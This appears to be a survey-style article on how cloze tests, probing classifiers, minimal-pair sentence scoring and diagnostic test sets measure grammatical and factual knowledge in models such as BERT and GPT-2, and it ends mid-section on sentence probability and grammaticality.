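# Cloze tests, probing classifiers and diagnostic test sets as measures of linguistic knowledge in language models

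## What is measured when a model is said to know grammar

A language model is a neural network trained to predict words from the other words in a text. Training involves a huge number of predictions, each followed by a small correction, with no labels for subjects and verbs and no list of rules. Yet current models almost always write grammatical sentences. Since the mid-2010s, linguists and computer scientists have been trying to find out what these networks learn about grammar and meaning in the process.

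Researchers rely mainly on three tools to measure what a language model knows about grammar. In a cloze test, the researcher removes a word from a text and checks which word the model predicts for the gap. In probing, the researcher trains a small second program, called a probe or probing classifier, to read a linguistic property (say, whether a noun is plural) from the numbers the model computes internally. A diagnostic test set is a collection of sentences, written by hand or generated from templates, in which success depends on one chosen linguistic contrast.

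Most of the evidence comes from English and from one family of models. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 papers on syntax in transformers, the network design behind nearly all current models. They found that 69% of the papers tested only English, and that 58% of the individual results came from BERT and its variants. Google released BERT in 2018, and it is tiny by present standards, so it matters which model a result comes from.

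### How a language model assigns probabilities

A model works on tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. Hao (2025) explains in *Generative linguistics, Large Language Models, and the social nature of scientific success* that the model's predictions depend on parameters, which are numbers set by training on a body of text. For a given position in a text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one.

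Left-to-right models, such as GPT-2 or Llama, predict each token from the tokens before it. Multiplying the predictions gives the probability of a whole sentence:

P(sentence) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". In practice researchers add up logarithms, because the product quickly becomes too small to handle. Masked models such as BERT instead replace one word with a placeholder token and predict the missing word from the words on both sides. This gives no chain of predictions to multiply, so scoring a sentence with BERT needs a workaround.

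In "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table", GPT-2 has to predict the verb from "The keys to the cabinet" alone, while BERT also receives "on the table". The later words sometimes reveal the answer. In "The keys to the cabinet ___ antiques", the plural "antiques" points to "are" even without the subject. Goldberg (2019) dropped the naturally occurring sentences with "is" or "are" for this reason when he adapted older tests to BERT in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*.

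The base version of BERT has 12 layers between its input and its prediction. Each layer computes a vector of 768 numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. At the start, "keys" gets the same word vector in every sentence. Each layer then recomputes every token's vector using the vectors at other positions, so the vector at the gap can come to carry information about "keys". In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) found that the placeholder's vector initially held no information about whether the missing verb was singular or plural, but that by the middle layers a simple classifier could recover nearly all of this information.

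### Grammatical, acceptable, plausible, likely

A sentence is grammatical if it follows the rules of the language. In Chomsky's standard example from 1957, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is nonsense, but English speakers recognise it as a well-formed sentence, and they do not recognise "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" as one. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) quotes his further argument that any statistical model would rule out both strings on the same grounds, since neither had occurred in English. This is false for neural models. Textbooks have since made the original sentence common, so a fair test needs a new one. GPT-2 assigns a probability of about 2⁻⁹⁰ to Futrell's (2026) example, "Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily", and 2⁻⁹³, one eighth as much, to the same words in reverse order.

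Acceptability is how good a sentence sounds to speakers, and researchers measure it by asking people for ratings. Grammaticality, by contrast, is a theoretical notion that nobody can observe directly, as Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016) stress in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*. It is one influence on the ratings, and difficulty of processing is another. In *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences*, Lasri, Seminck and colleagues (2022) take an example from the psychologists Bock and Miller: "The readiness of our conventional forces are at an all-time low." The agreement rule requires "is", but people often prefer the version with "are".

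Plausibility depends on what a sentence means. "The cook tasted the soup" and "The soup tasted the cook" are equally grammatical, but only the first describes something that happens.

The last property, likelihood, is the probability that a string of words occurs in text. Lau and colleagues compare "I saw a cat" with "I saw a yak". Speakers find the two about equally acceptable, but the rare word "yak" makes the second less probable. Such effects can outweigh the effect of grammaticality. Futrell and Mahowald report that GPT-2 assigns a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ to the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" and only 2⁻⁵⁵ to "The ancient crustaceans expired". Likelihood is the only one of the four properties that a language model estimates directly, and the other three have to be inferred.

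That inference usually relies on a minimal pair, which is two sentences that differ in one respect, one of them acceptable and the other not. An example is "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table". Both have the same length and nearly the same words, and a reader would take them to mean the same thing, so a difference in probability is more likely to come from the agreement error. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) makes the shared meaning part of the definition. It gives the example of GPT-2, which assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". Only one word differs, but it changes the number of moons, and people mostly write about a single moon.

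### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. Knowing that a verb agrees with its subject is part of competence, while breaking off mid-sentence because the phone rings is part of performance. On this view, people who accept "The readiness of our conventional forces are" know the rule but have slipped in applying it.

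A model can therefore pass a test without having the knowledge being tested, or fail despite having it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the example of a student who passes by cheating and another who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. Psychologists allow for both possibilities, and the paper criticizes research on language models for almost always considering only the first.

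Lasri, Seminck and colleagues gave BERT and 270 people a choice between two verb forms in sentences with nine different structures. Some sentences made sense, and others were nonsense like "The admissions sing". Both BERT and the people made more errors on the nonsense, especially when a noun of the other number stood between subject and verb, even though agreement should not in principle depend on meaning. If such errors do not show that people lack the agreement rule, they do not by themselves show that BERT lacks it. However, BERT's accuracy fell further than people's, which the researchers suggest could reflect a heavier reliance on nearby words.

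Researchers disagree about where a language model's competence would be located, if it has any. Hu and Levy, in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), locate it in the probabilities that the model assigns to strings, and treat the model's answers to questions as performance. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) locates competence in the model's internal states and treats string probabilities as closer to performance. The same sentence probability can therefore be evidence of competence on one account and of performance on another. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) requires that the relevant property, such as the number of the subject, cause the model's behaviour, and that irrelevant properties have no effect on it. Millière, in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), is more cautious,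 and treats models trained on text that people produced as primarily models of performance. Whether they can also serve as models of competence depends on disputed assumptions about how closely performance reflects competence.

"Competence" also has a broader sense. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald et al., 2023) distinguishes formal competence, the capacity to produce and understand well-formed language, from functional competence, the capacity to use language to do things in the world. Grammatical agreement is part of formal competence.

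### Three readings of "the model knows the rule"

Grammatical "competence" can mean several things. One example is the English rule that a verb agrees in number with its subject. "The model knows this rule" may mean that the model's output follows it, with more probability assigned to the right verb form than to the wrong one. It may mean that the hidden states encode the subject's number, so that it can be read from them. Or it may mean that the model uses the rule in its computation, so that the encoded number causes it to favour "are" over "is".

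Each reading has its own methods. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues divide the research into three kinds. Behavioural work examines outputs, classifier work looks for encoded information, and causal work changes the hidden states and observes the effect on the output. They call the classifier work "diagnostic probing", a label unrelated to diagnostic test sets. Causal work is the rarest, and Graichen and colleagues found such interventions in only 19% of studies.

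The logical connection between the readings is loose. A model cannot use information that its hidden states do not contain, so use implies encoding. Encoding does not imply use, because a classifier may detect information that plays no part in the model's prediction. Correct output does not establish use of R either. A network that made every verb agree with the first noun of the sentence would get "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" right but "Near the keys is a lamp" wrong. A model might also use R and still make errors, when some other influence on the prediction outweighs it.

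Philosophers discuss the same problem in terms of representation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, holds that a pattern of activity represents a property only if the system uses the information to perform its task. She adds that misrepresentation must be possible, so that the account can explain failures as well as successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to building the task into the definition, because a claim that a model represents number for one task explains less than a claim that it represents number in general. The objection has some force for grammar, since a rule of English is supposed to hold in any sentence a speaker produces.

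### One sentence, three measures

In "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table", the subject, "keys", is plural, but the noun next to the gap, "cabinet", is singular and could mislead.

For the cloze test, the researcher gives BERT the sentence with the placeholder in the gap and compares the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is". Suppose, for illustration, that P(are) = 0.60 and P(is) = 0.15, with the remaining 0.25 spread over "were", "lay" and the rest of the vocabulary. The model passes because P(are) exceeds P(is).

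A correct result on one sentence is weak evidence that a model knows grammar, partly because "is" and "are" differ in frequency. Futrell and Mahowald describe the usual remedy, which is to test singular and plural subjects with both singular and plural verbs. In the GPT-2 results they show, the correct verb was always more probable than the incorrect one after plural subjects, but only 79% of the time after singular subjects. People score about 85% on this task. When the comparison instead kept the verb the same and changed the subject, "is" was more probable after the correct subject in every case, and "are" in 95% of cases. The same model's score on the same rule therefore depends on whether the researcher holds the subject or the verb constant.

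To probe for the same rule, the researcher collects many sentences and labels each subject as singular or plural. BERT processes the sentences with its parameters frozen, and the researcher saves the hidden state r at one chosen position and layer. The probe is a separate classifier, in the simplest case

P(plural | r) = σ(θ · r + b)

where θ is a list of 768 weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only θ and b. On new sentences the probe might then return 0.97 for "plural" when it receives the hidden state at the gap in our example (again an invented figure). Position matters here. Reading "plural" at the word "keys" is unremarkable, since the word itself is plural. Reading it at the gap shows that the information has travelled to where the verb needs it. In neither case has the probe found the rule itself, only an ingredient of it.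 Belinkov, in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), adds that the score depends on the classifier and on the data used to train it as well as on the model.

For a diagnostic test set, the researcher surrounds the sentence with others that isolate the misleading noun:

| Sentence | Correct verb | Verb if the nearest noun decided |
|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinets ___ on the table | are | are |
| The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table | are | is |
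| The key to the cabinet ___ on the table | is | is |
| The key to the cabinets ___ on the table | is | are |

A model that always matched the verb to the nearest noun would get the first and third sentences right and the other two wrong. Goldberg's results for BERT-base suggest how much the intervening words matter. The model chose the correct verb in all 120 simple pairs such as "The author laughs", and in 85% of the 19,440 pairs where a prepositional phrase separated the subject from its verb.

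### Items and scoring methods

The table above lists only test sentences, and a researcher must decide how to take a result from the model before there is anything to score. The four common methods are to compare the model's word predictions at the gap, compare the probabilities of the completed sentences, apply a probe to the hidden states, and ask the model directly whether a sentence is grammatical. Asking directly also tests whether the model understands the question. Hu and colleagues point out that a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical" could have learned the same grammar and still be unable to answer.

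Of the three measures, word prediction and probing are therefore scoring methods, while a diagnostic test set supplies items that any of the four methods can score. For example, Goldberg's experiment on constructed sentences was both a cloze test and a diagnostic test.

Results are easier to interpret when the effects of the test items and the scoring method are kept separate. Changing the items can change the result even when the model and scoring method stay the same. BERT-base scored 97% on natural sentences with one misleading noun, 85% on constructed sentences with a prepositional phrase, and 83% on nonsense sentences. Changing the scoring method can also change the result on the same items. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained a probe to tell ordinary sentences from scrambled ones in six open models of 1 to 9 billion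 parameters. The probe separated good sentences from bad ones better than sentence probability did on BLiMP, a widely used English set of minimal pairs, but sentence probability did better on pairs that differed only in plausibility. If a study compares a probe's accuracy on one set of sentences with a probability score on another, a gap between the two numbers could come from either the sentences or the scoring method.

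## Cloze tests: predicting a hidden word

Wilson Taylor introduced the cloze procedure in 1953 to measure how readable a text is. He deleted words from a passage and asked people to fill the gaps. The more words they restored, the more readable he took the passage to be. The name comes from "closure", a term in Gestalt psychology for people's tendency to complete a familiar pattern, such as a circle with a piece missing. In notes on Taylor's "Cloze Procedure", Matuschak (2022) stresses that Taylor wanted words to be deleted mechanically. Taylor contrasted this with the usual sentence-completion test, in which the examiner picks each blank to check a particular piece of knowledge.

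By that standard, most cloze tests of language models are really sentence-completion tests. In "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table", the researcher leaves out the verb to test subject-verb agreement.

It is unclear what a cloze score measures, even for human readers. *Getting Closure on Cloze* (McKamey, 2014) found 1,644 studies of the procedure in one group of databases and reports that language testers still disagree about which skills people use to fill a blank. Some think deleting every nth word mostly tests knowledge of single sentences and misses higher-order reading skills.

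### Masked-word training as a cloze task

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) say Taylor's task inspired the training of their model, BERT. The training program picks 15% of the tokens in a text at random, which is close to Taylor's mechanical deletion, and BERT has to predict each of them. A placeholder replaces 80% of the chosen tokens, a random token replaces another 10%, and the last 10% stay as they are. Devlin and colleagues use this mixture because the placeholder does not appear when developers later adapt BERT to other tasks, so a model trained only on placeholders would be less well prepared for them.

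After each prediction, training adjusts BERT's parameters to reduce the penalty −log P(original word), which depends only on the probability BERT gave to the word that was in the text. If "Birds have ___" continued with "wings" half of the time in the training text and with "feathers" a third of the time, BERT would get the lowest average penalty by giving them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/3. So training pushes BERT's probabilities towards how often each word fills such a gap, regardless of which words would be correct there. Many of the disputes about cloze results arise from this difference between frequency and correctness.

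### How to run and score a test

The researcher replaces one word of a sentence with the placeholder and runs the model. From the vector h at the gap, the model computes a score for each word w in its vocabulary, z(w) = u(w) · h + b(w), where u(w) is a list of weights for that word and b(w) is a constant. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(w | context) = exp(z(w)) / Σᵥ exp(z(v))

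The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, about 30,000 tokens for BERT. The same test works for a left-to-right model if the gap comes at the end of the sentence. If the gap is earlier, researchers usually compare the probabilities of the completed sentences instead.

Researchers can use this distribution to score a model in several ways. The strictest is top-1 accuracy, the share of items where the expected word ranks first. Top-5 accuracy only requires the expected word to be among the five most probable.

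A preference score, such as the comparison of P(are) with P(is), does not depend on the rest of the vocabulary. The ratio of the two probabilities is exp(z(are) − z(is)), because the sum in the denominator cancels. A model can therefore pass even if it assigns both words very low probabilities. Some researchers require the right word to lead by a minimum margin, so that a tiny difference does not count as a pass.

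The spread of the distribution indicates how strongly the context narrows down the answer. A common measure is entropy, H = −Σ P(w) log₂ P(w). It is 0 if one word has all the probability, and about 15 bits if 30,000 words share it equally. Entropy does not depend on whether the most probable words are right.

Finally, a researcher can compare the model with people. Psychologists define the cloze probability of a word as the proportion of people who choose it to fill the gap. If 74 out of 100 people complete a sentence with "lipstick", its cloze probability is 0.74.

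These scores can disagree on a single item. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) gave BERT-large the sentence "Birds have ___", with "feathers" as the expected answer. The model's five most probable words, with probabilities converted from logarithms, were "wings" (17%), "nests" (4.5%), "feathers" (4.1%), "died" (2.5%) and "eggs" (2%). BERT fails this item on top-1 accuracy but passes on top-5. It would pass a preference test between "feathers" and any word outside the top five, but fail one between "feathers" and "nests". The five words together have only about 30% of the probability, so the distribution is quite spread out. BERT's first choice would count as an error even if most people also answered "wings".

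All five words make a grammatical sentence, including "died", which turns "have" into an auxiliary verb. The top-1 error is therefore no evidence of a gap in BERT's grammar, and little evidence of one in its knowledge of birds. People also miss the target word more often when the context is ambiguous. In *Towards automatic scoring of cloze items by selecting low-ambiguity contexts*, Horsmann and Zesch (2014) ranked cloze items by ambiguity. Participants supplied the target word 59.9% of the time on the least ambiguous items and 36.5% on the most ambiguous.

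### Subject-verb agreement

Agreement suits the preference score because there are only two candidates and the rule determines which is correct. Goldberg used the score to test BERT on agreement, with sentences from three earlier studies of recurrent networks, an older design that processes text word by word.

The natural sentences came from Wikipedia and had one to four nouns between the subject and the verb, all differing from the subject in grammatical number. BERT-base was 97% accurate with one such noun and about as accurate with four, although only 254 sentences had four. It may have seen some of these sentences during training, since its training text included Wikipedia.

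The nonsense sentences replace the content words with random words of the same grammatical type, so the model can't rely on memory and gets little help from meaning. BERT-base's lower score on these 383 pairs comes mostly from the strangeness of the words. The misleading nouns do not seem to be the main cause, because the model scored 84% on pairs without one and 81% on the 63 pairs with exactly one.

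BERT-base scored 85% on the constructed sentences with a prepositional phrase, matching people's score in the earlier study, while the recurrent network scored 57%. But when the agreeing subject and verb were inside a clause, as in "the mechanics said the author laughs", BERT-base scored 83% and the recurrent network 99%. Goldberg warns that the models' scores are not directly comparable, because BERT had more training text and could also use the words after the verb. Greater model size did not help much, and BERT-large did slightly worse than BERT-base on the nonsense sentences.

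*Does BERT agree?* (2019) extended the test to 26 languages and to other kinds of agreement, such as agreement between a noun and its adjective. BERT's accuracy was 94.3% overall and above 60% in every language, but clearly lower in a handful of languages than in the rest. *Evaluating German Transformer Language Models with Syntactic Agreement Tests* (2020) notes that accuracy in this experiment fell as the distance between the agreeing words and the number of misleading nouns grew.

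### Role reversal, categories and negation

Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, shifted the focus from grammar towards meaning. She took her sentences from human experiments that measured the N400, an electrical brain response that occurs about 400 milliseconds after a word and varies with how well the word fits. In each experiment, the N400 was insensitive to some information that people use when they have time to think about a completion. The sentences are therefore hard for any system that predicts words from loose association.

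One set tests common sense. In one item, a man complains that he cannot get the red colour off his face after a kiss, and asks the woman to stop wearing that ___. The expected word is "lipstick", and the wrong options are "mascara" and "bracelet". The role-reversal set has 44 pairs, such as "the restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had ___" and the same sentence with "customer" and "waitress" swapped, where "served" fits only the first version. The simple negation set combines 18 nouns with their categories, as in "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___", and compares "bird" with "tree" as completions.

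The results for BERT-large show how much depends on the choice of score:

| Items | Top-1 | Top-5 | Better word or context preferred | Preferred by more than 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (34 contexts) | 35.3% | 52.9% | 79.4% | 58.8% |
| Role reversal (88 sentences) | 13.6% | 37.5% | 86.4% | 43.2% |
| Category, affirmative (18 nouns) | 44.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Category, negated (18 nouns) | not scored | not scored | 0% | 0% |

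On role reversal, BERT-large ranked the expected verb first in only about one sentence in seven, yet it usually gave that verb more probability in the right context than in the reversed one, so word order clearly affected its predictions. It ranked "served" first for both versions of the restaurant sentence, but gave the word a probability 0.6 higher when the waitress did the serving. It failed to find a better verb for the reversed version. Most of the model's probability differences between the two contexts were small, while the average difference in people's cloze probabilities was 0.233.

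BERT-large made a different kind of error on the common-sense items. In one, Pablo wants to cut lumber for shelves. He asks to borrow his neighbour's ___. The model's first suggestions were "car", "house" and "room", which people do borrow but which wouldn't help him cut lumber. The model did make some use of context, since shuffling the words of the first sentence in each item cut top-1 accuracy from 35.3% to 17.4%.

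In the affirmative category sentences, every top-1 error repeated the subject, as in "A daisy is a daisy", which is true but uninformative. This is why top-1 accuracy is so far below top-5 accuracy.

The negated sentences produced the best-known result. BERT gave the false completion more probability than the true one for all 18 nouns. For example, it gave "bird" more probability than "tree" after "A robin is not a". Ettinger then tried sentences that people would be more likely to say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___". BERT-large gave the true completion more probability in all of these negated sentences, but in none of the less natural ones. She suspects the difference comes from how often such statements occur in the training text, not from naturalness itself.

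Neither result shows whether BERT represents what "not" means. Hardly anyone writes "A robin is not a tree", because it is obvious. Training a model to predict what people write therefore does little to make it favour that sentence, even if the model encodes that it is true. BERT's success on natural sentences is equally ambiguous, because it could come from having learned common phrases. Ettinger advises caution because the test sets are small, with the natural and less natural sentences drawn from only 16 contexts.

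### Factual cloze tests and their negations

Petroni and colleagues used the cloze format to test knowledge of facts. To build their test set, LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), they took facts from sources such as Wikidata and used hand-written templates to turn each into a sentence with a gap. By their definition, a model knows that Dante was born in Florence if it correctly fills the gap in "Dante was born in ___".

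On the Wikidata facts, which cover 41 relations, BERT-large ranked the right answer first 32.3% of the time. It scored 74.5% on relations with one answer per subject and one subject per answer, such as capitals, and 24.3% on relations where a subject can have several answers and an answer can have several subjects. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22%. Petroni and colleagues caution that BERT could have learned which names occur together without "understanding" the sentences that state the facts.

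Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested this possibility by adding "not" to LAMA sentences to create 42,867 negated items. BERT-large's top word for "Birds can ___" was "fly", with a probability of about 61%, and its top word for "Birds cannot ___" was also "fly", at about 74%. In the two largest groups of facts, the top prediction stayed the same in 45% and 54% of cases on average. Adding "not" also changed the ranking of the whole vocabulary very little. For most groups of facts, it changed the ranking less than putting a different subject in the same template did, such as replacing Einstein with Newton in a sentence about birthplace.

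Kassner and Schütze reasonably assume that a sentence and its negation should have different answers. But a changed answer does not always show understanding, because almost any word makes a negated sentence true. For "Lexus is not owned by ___", a model predicted "Ferrari", and nearly any other company would have been as good an answer. Kassner and Schütze also point out that the test gives the model no way to decline to answer.

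They also put a misleading word in front of questions that BERT-large had answered correctly. For "Talk? Birds can ___", the top prediction changed to "talk". When the added word was a wrong answer that BERT already ranked highly, accuracy on the largest group of facts fell from 100% to about 40%. Random words of the wrong type lowered accuracy much less. A person who knew the answer would ignore the added word, so BERT's correct answers seem to depend partly on association with nearby words.

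One explanation for the negation results is that negated sentences are rare in ordinary text. Kassner and Schütze tested this by training a BERT-base model from scratch on an artificial language with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. The language had 200 invented subjects and ten pairs of opposite adjectives, and a subject that "is good" also "is not bad". The model correctly completed about 90% of the sentences it had seen but only 20% of new ones that followed from them. Rarity therefore does not fully explain the results, at least in this artificial language. After further training on sentences labelled true or false, the same model classified every new sentence correctly, which shows that the network could learn the distinction but had not learned it from predicting masked words.

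### Larger test sets and other models

*Life after BERT* (Lialin, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested more families of models on Ettinger's sentences, including RoBERTa (BERT with more training text), GPT-2 and T5, a Google model that generates the missing text. Most did better than BERT's 0% on the simple negated sentences. RoBERTa-large, for example, preferred the true word in 33.3% of these sentences.

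The better scores on negated sentences were almost entirely offset by worse scores on the affirmative ones, where RoBERTa-large scored 66.7%. The two versions of each sentence use the same pair of words, so a model that ignored "not" would choose the same word both times and be right exactly once. Its two scores would add up to 100%, as RoBERTa-large's do. A model that always chose the true word would reach a total of 200%, but none of the 22 models compared got above about 111%.

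Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023), in *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, expanded the negation and role-reversal sets from 18 and 44 pairs to at least 750 each. They generated some examples from templates and had GPT-3, OpenAI's left-to-right model, write others, which they then cleaned by hand. The original sets were too small to rank models. The chance of detecting a real difference between the two best models was 1% on the original negation set and 26% on the original role-reversal set. On the sets written by GPT-3, it rose to 100% and 72%.

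BERT-large's top-5 accuracy on affirmative category sentences dropped from 100% to 65% on the template set and 54% on the generated set. GPT-3's accuracy dropped from 94% to 66% and 63%, respectively. GPT-3's score on role reversal fell from 44% to 25%, although GPT-3 had generated the sentences.

Shivagunde and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 can generate such examples without being able to solve them. The human results suggest this may be because writing a sentence with a sensible verb is much easier than guessing which sensible verb someone else chose. Two people completed a sample of 100 role-reversal sentences, and their first answer matched the expected verb only 10% of the time. They also hardly agreed with each other beyond chance. Many verbs fit these sentences, but the answer key contains just one.

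The paper also reports that most models, BERT included, are more sensitive to negation than results on the small sets had indicated, and gives GPT-3 a sensitivity of 100%. But "sensitivity" here means only that the top prediction changes when "not" is added. In Ettinger's data, BERT-large's first choice was "bird" for "A robin is a ___" and "robin" for "A robin is not a ___". This change counts as sensitivity, although the new answer is false. The finding is compatible with Ettinger's score of 0%, which was based on whether the model preferred the true word.

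Researchers still use LAMA and its negated version, for instance in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025). The GPT-3 version in the 2023 comparison is several generations old, so its scores don't show how current models handle negation.

### Limits of the method, and some replies

The expected answer usually has to be a single token. Goldberg discarded 23,368 of the 152,300 constructed pairs because one of their verbs, such as "admires", was not in BERT's vocabulary as a whole word. Ettinger lost 32 of her 120 role-reversal sentences for the same reason. The problem gets worse when a study compares models with different vocabularies. *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020) cut about 15% of LAMA so that RoBERTa could produce every answer. The excluded words tend to be rarer, so cloze results mostly show how a model handles common words. Petroni and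 colleagues defend the restriction, arguing that predicting several tokens requires extra choices, such as how to correct for length, that would obscure what the test is meant to measure. Scoring complete sentences avoids the restriction but requires those same choices.

Cloze scores also favour frequent words. In LAMA, BERT-large was more accurate when the answer occurred often in its training text, while the frequency of the subject made no such difference. Preference tests such as "is" against "are" have this weakness too. Ettinger's role-reversal test largely avoids it in the same way as the GPT-2 comparison that kept the verb fixed, by using one word in two contexts:

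log P(served | … which customer the waitress had) − log P(served | … which waitress the customer had)

The overall frequency of "served" raises both terms, so it mostly cancels out. The two contexts also contain the same words, so what remains is mainly the effect of word order.

Many items mix knowledge of language with knowledge of the world. Lialin and colleagues mention one about a child pretending to be an animal like Eeyore, where the answer is "donkey". Only one of the authors could complete it. They also judged 79.4% of their largest T5 model's predictions on the common-sense items to be grammatical and sensible, although its top-5 accuracy was 58.8%. For questions about grammar, the best remedy is an item in which world knowledge cannot help, such as a choice between "is" and "are" in a nonsense sentence. Such items have their own drawback, since BERT scores lower on nonsense.

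Wording may be the most troublesome limit, because even punctuation matters. BERT's top-5 accuracy on the common-sense items was 52.9% with a full stop after the gap and 3% without one. The full stop marks the gap as the end of the sentence, and without it a word that begins a longer phrase is also a good prediction. Ettinger added the full stop for this reason, but someone who left it out could easily have concluded that BERT had no common sense.

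Petroni and colleagues accept that another template might have worked better and treat their scores as a lower bound on a model's knowledge. This is a fair way to account for failures that may be due to the wording, but it works less well for successes, because a model can predict the right word without knowledge of the fact. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of this research, cites evidence that BERT can predict LAMA answers from shallow cues in the words.

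Using several wordings helps with both problems if the researcher reports all of them. Lialin and colleagues tried four new phrasings of a test on negation and antonyms with GPT-2. The smallest model scored 59.6% with its best phrasing, but the largest scored 48.4% with the same phrasing, slightly below chance. Picking the best wording for each model would have hidden this. According to the 2021 review, searching for good wordings automatically can also pick up which answers are common in the test and raise the score without revealing any more knowledge.

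## What sentence probability says about grammar

A test with a single blank cannot cover every rule of grammar. "Who does Amanda find while thinking about Lucille?" is grammatical and "Who does Amanda find Lucille while thinking about?" is not, but both contain the same words, so there is no single word to hide. Researchers instead compare the model's scores for the two complete sentences.

### Scoring a complete sentence

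For a left-to-right model, the score of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The sum is negative, so a score closer to zero means the sentence is more probable.

For masked models, Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, studied a substitute called the pseudo-log-likelihood. The researcher makes one copy of the sentence for each token, masks a different token in each copy, and adds up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the hidden tokens:

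PLL(s) = Σₜ log P(wₜ | all other tokens of s)

The two scores can differ a lot. For "San Francisco", a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters gives −7.749 for "San", which is hard to predict without context, and −0.944 for "Francisco" after "San", for a total of −8.693. RoBERTa-large gives −0.006 for "San" when it has "Francisco" as context, and −1.000 for "Francisco" when it has "San", for a total of −1.006. Each word makes the other easy to predict, and the pseudo-log-likelihood counts this twice. It therefore measures how well the words of a sentence fit together. It is not the logarithm of a real probability, because a log probability of −1.006 would mean that about 37% of all two-word texts are "San Francisco".

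This may be an advantage for testing grammar, because a rare sentence can be grammatical. On BLiMP, BERT-base scored the better sentence higher in 84.2% of pairs, RoBERTa-large in 86.5% and GPT-2 in 82.6%, while people chose the better sentence in 88.6%. BERT was trained on less than half as much text as GPT-2, so more data cannot explain its lead. RoBERTa's lead over GPT-2 was around 10 points on questions like the one about Amanda. Salazar and colleagues attribute GPT-2's weakness there to its left-to-right scoring, not to learning by word prediction as such.

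The pseudo-log-likelihood has a flaw, which Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, identified and corrected. BERT's vocabulary has no entry for "souvenir", so the model processes the word as three tokens: "so", "uven" and "ir". Each piece is easy to guess from the other two, and the rare word gets a very good score even where it is unexpected. The correction hides the piece that the model has to predict and also the later pieces of the same word:

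| Piece to predict | Other pieces visible, original score | Other pieces visible, corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| so | uven, ir | none |
| uven | so, ir | so |
| ir | so, uven | so, uven |

The rest of the sentence stays visible throughout. Kauf and Ivanova compared the scores on 782 pairs of short sentences such as "The traveler lost the souvenir". With the original score, sentences with more tokens tended to score higher, although longer sentences would be expected to have lower probabilities. The corrected score removed this pattern and agreed much better with GPT-2. The correction matters less on BLiMP, where it raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points for the four BERT and RoBERTa models tested.

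### From a higher probability to knowledge of a rule

Researchers often conclude from such comparisons that a model knows a rule. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The two sentences in each pair express the same thing, and only one of them breaks the rule.
2. Other influences on probability, such as the topic, the length and the rarity of the words, therefore affect both sentences about equally.
3. The model gives the grammatical sentence more probability in nearly all pairs, including pairs it cannot have memorised.
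4. No simpler pattern, such as agreement with the nearest noun, would produce the same preferences.
5. So the model's probabilities are sensitive to the rule.
6. A model whose probabilities are sensitive to a rule knows the rule.

The last premise is true by definition if "knows" means only that the model's output follows the rule. If "knows" means that the hidden states encode the relevant information, or that the model uses it, sentence probabilities are not enough to show that the model knows the rule. Most of the dispute, however, is about whether probability can reveal anything about grammar.

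The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that the distinction between likely and grammatical is "entirely foreign" to language models. People can recognise that a sentence is unlikely but correct, or likely but incorrect. In Katzir's view, a model relies only on likelihood, so it will generally choose a likely error over an unlikely correct sentence. Katzir supports this with an example in which ChatGPT was asked how to continue "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday". It chose "are" over "destroys", although the subject, "duck", is singular.

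The example is weak evidence about probability because it records an answer to a direct question, and the two continuations differ in meaning as well as grammar. A choice between "is" and "are" would have been fairer. But the general point still needs an answer, since training penalises a model only for assigning low probability to the words that occur.

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) also object to the use of pairs. Their *Reply to Hu et al* defends an earlier study in which three OpenAI models had judged the grammaticality of sentences at close to chance. Critics had instead compared the probabilities of minimal pairs and reported near-perfect results. Leivada and colleagues argue that this holds models to an easier standard, because people can judge a sentence without seeing its partner. If probability reflects grammaticality, grammatical sentences should fall above some threshold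 and ungrammatical ones below it. For two versions of GPT-3, the best possible threshold classified only 60% and 58% of the sentences correctly. The same researchers later found accuracies of 55% to 61% for 13 open models. They also suggest that a model may favour well-formed sentences simply because its training text contains more of them.

### Messages and errors

Hu and colleagues reply with a simple model of how text comes about. A writer has a message m and puts it into words, usually following the rules of the language (G = 1) but sometimes making an error (G = 0). The probability of a string s adds up all the ways in which it could have arisen:

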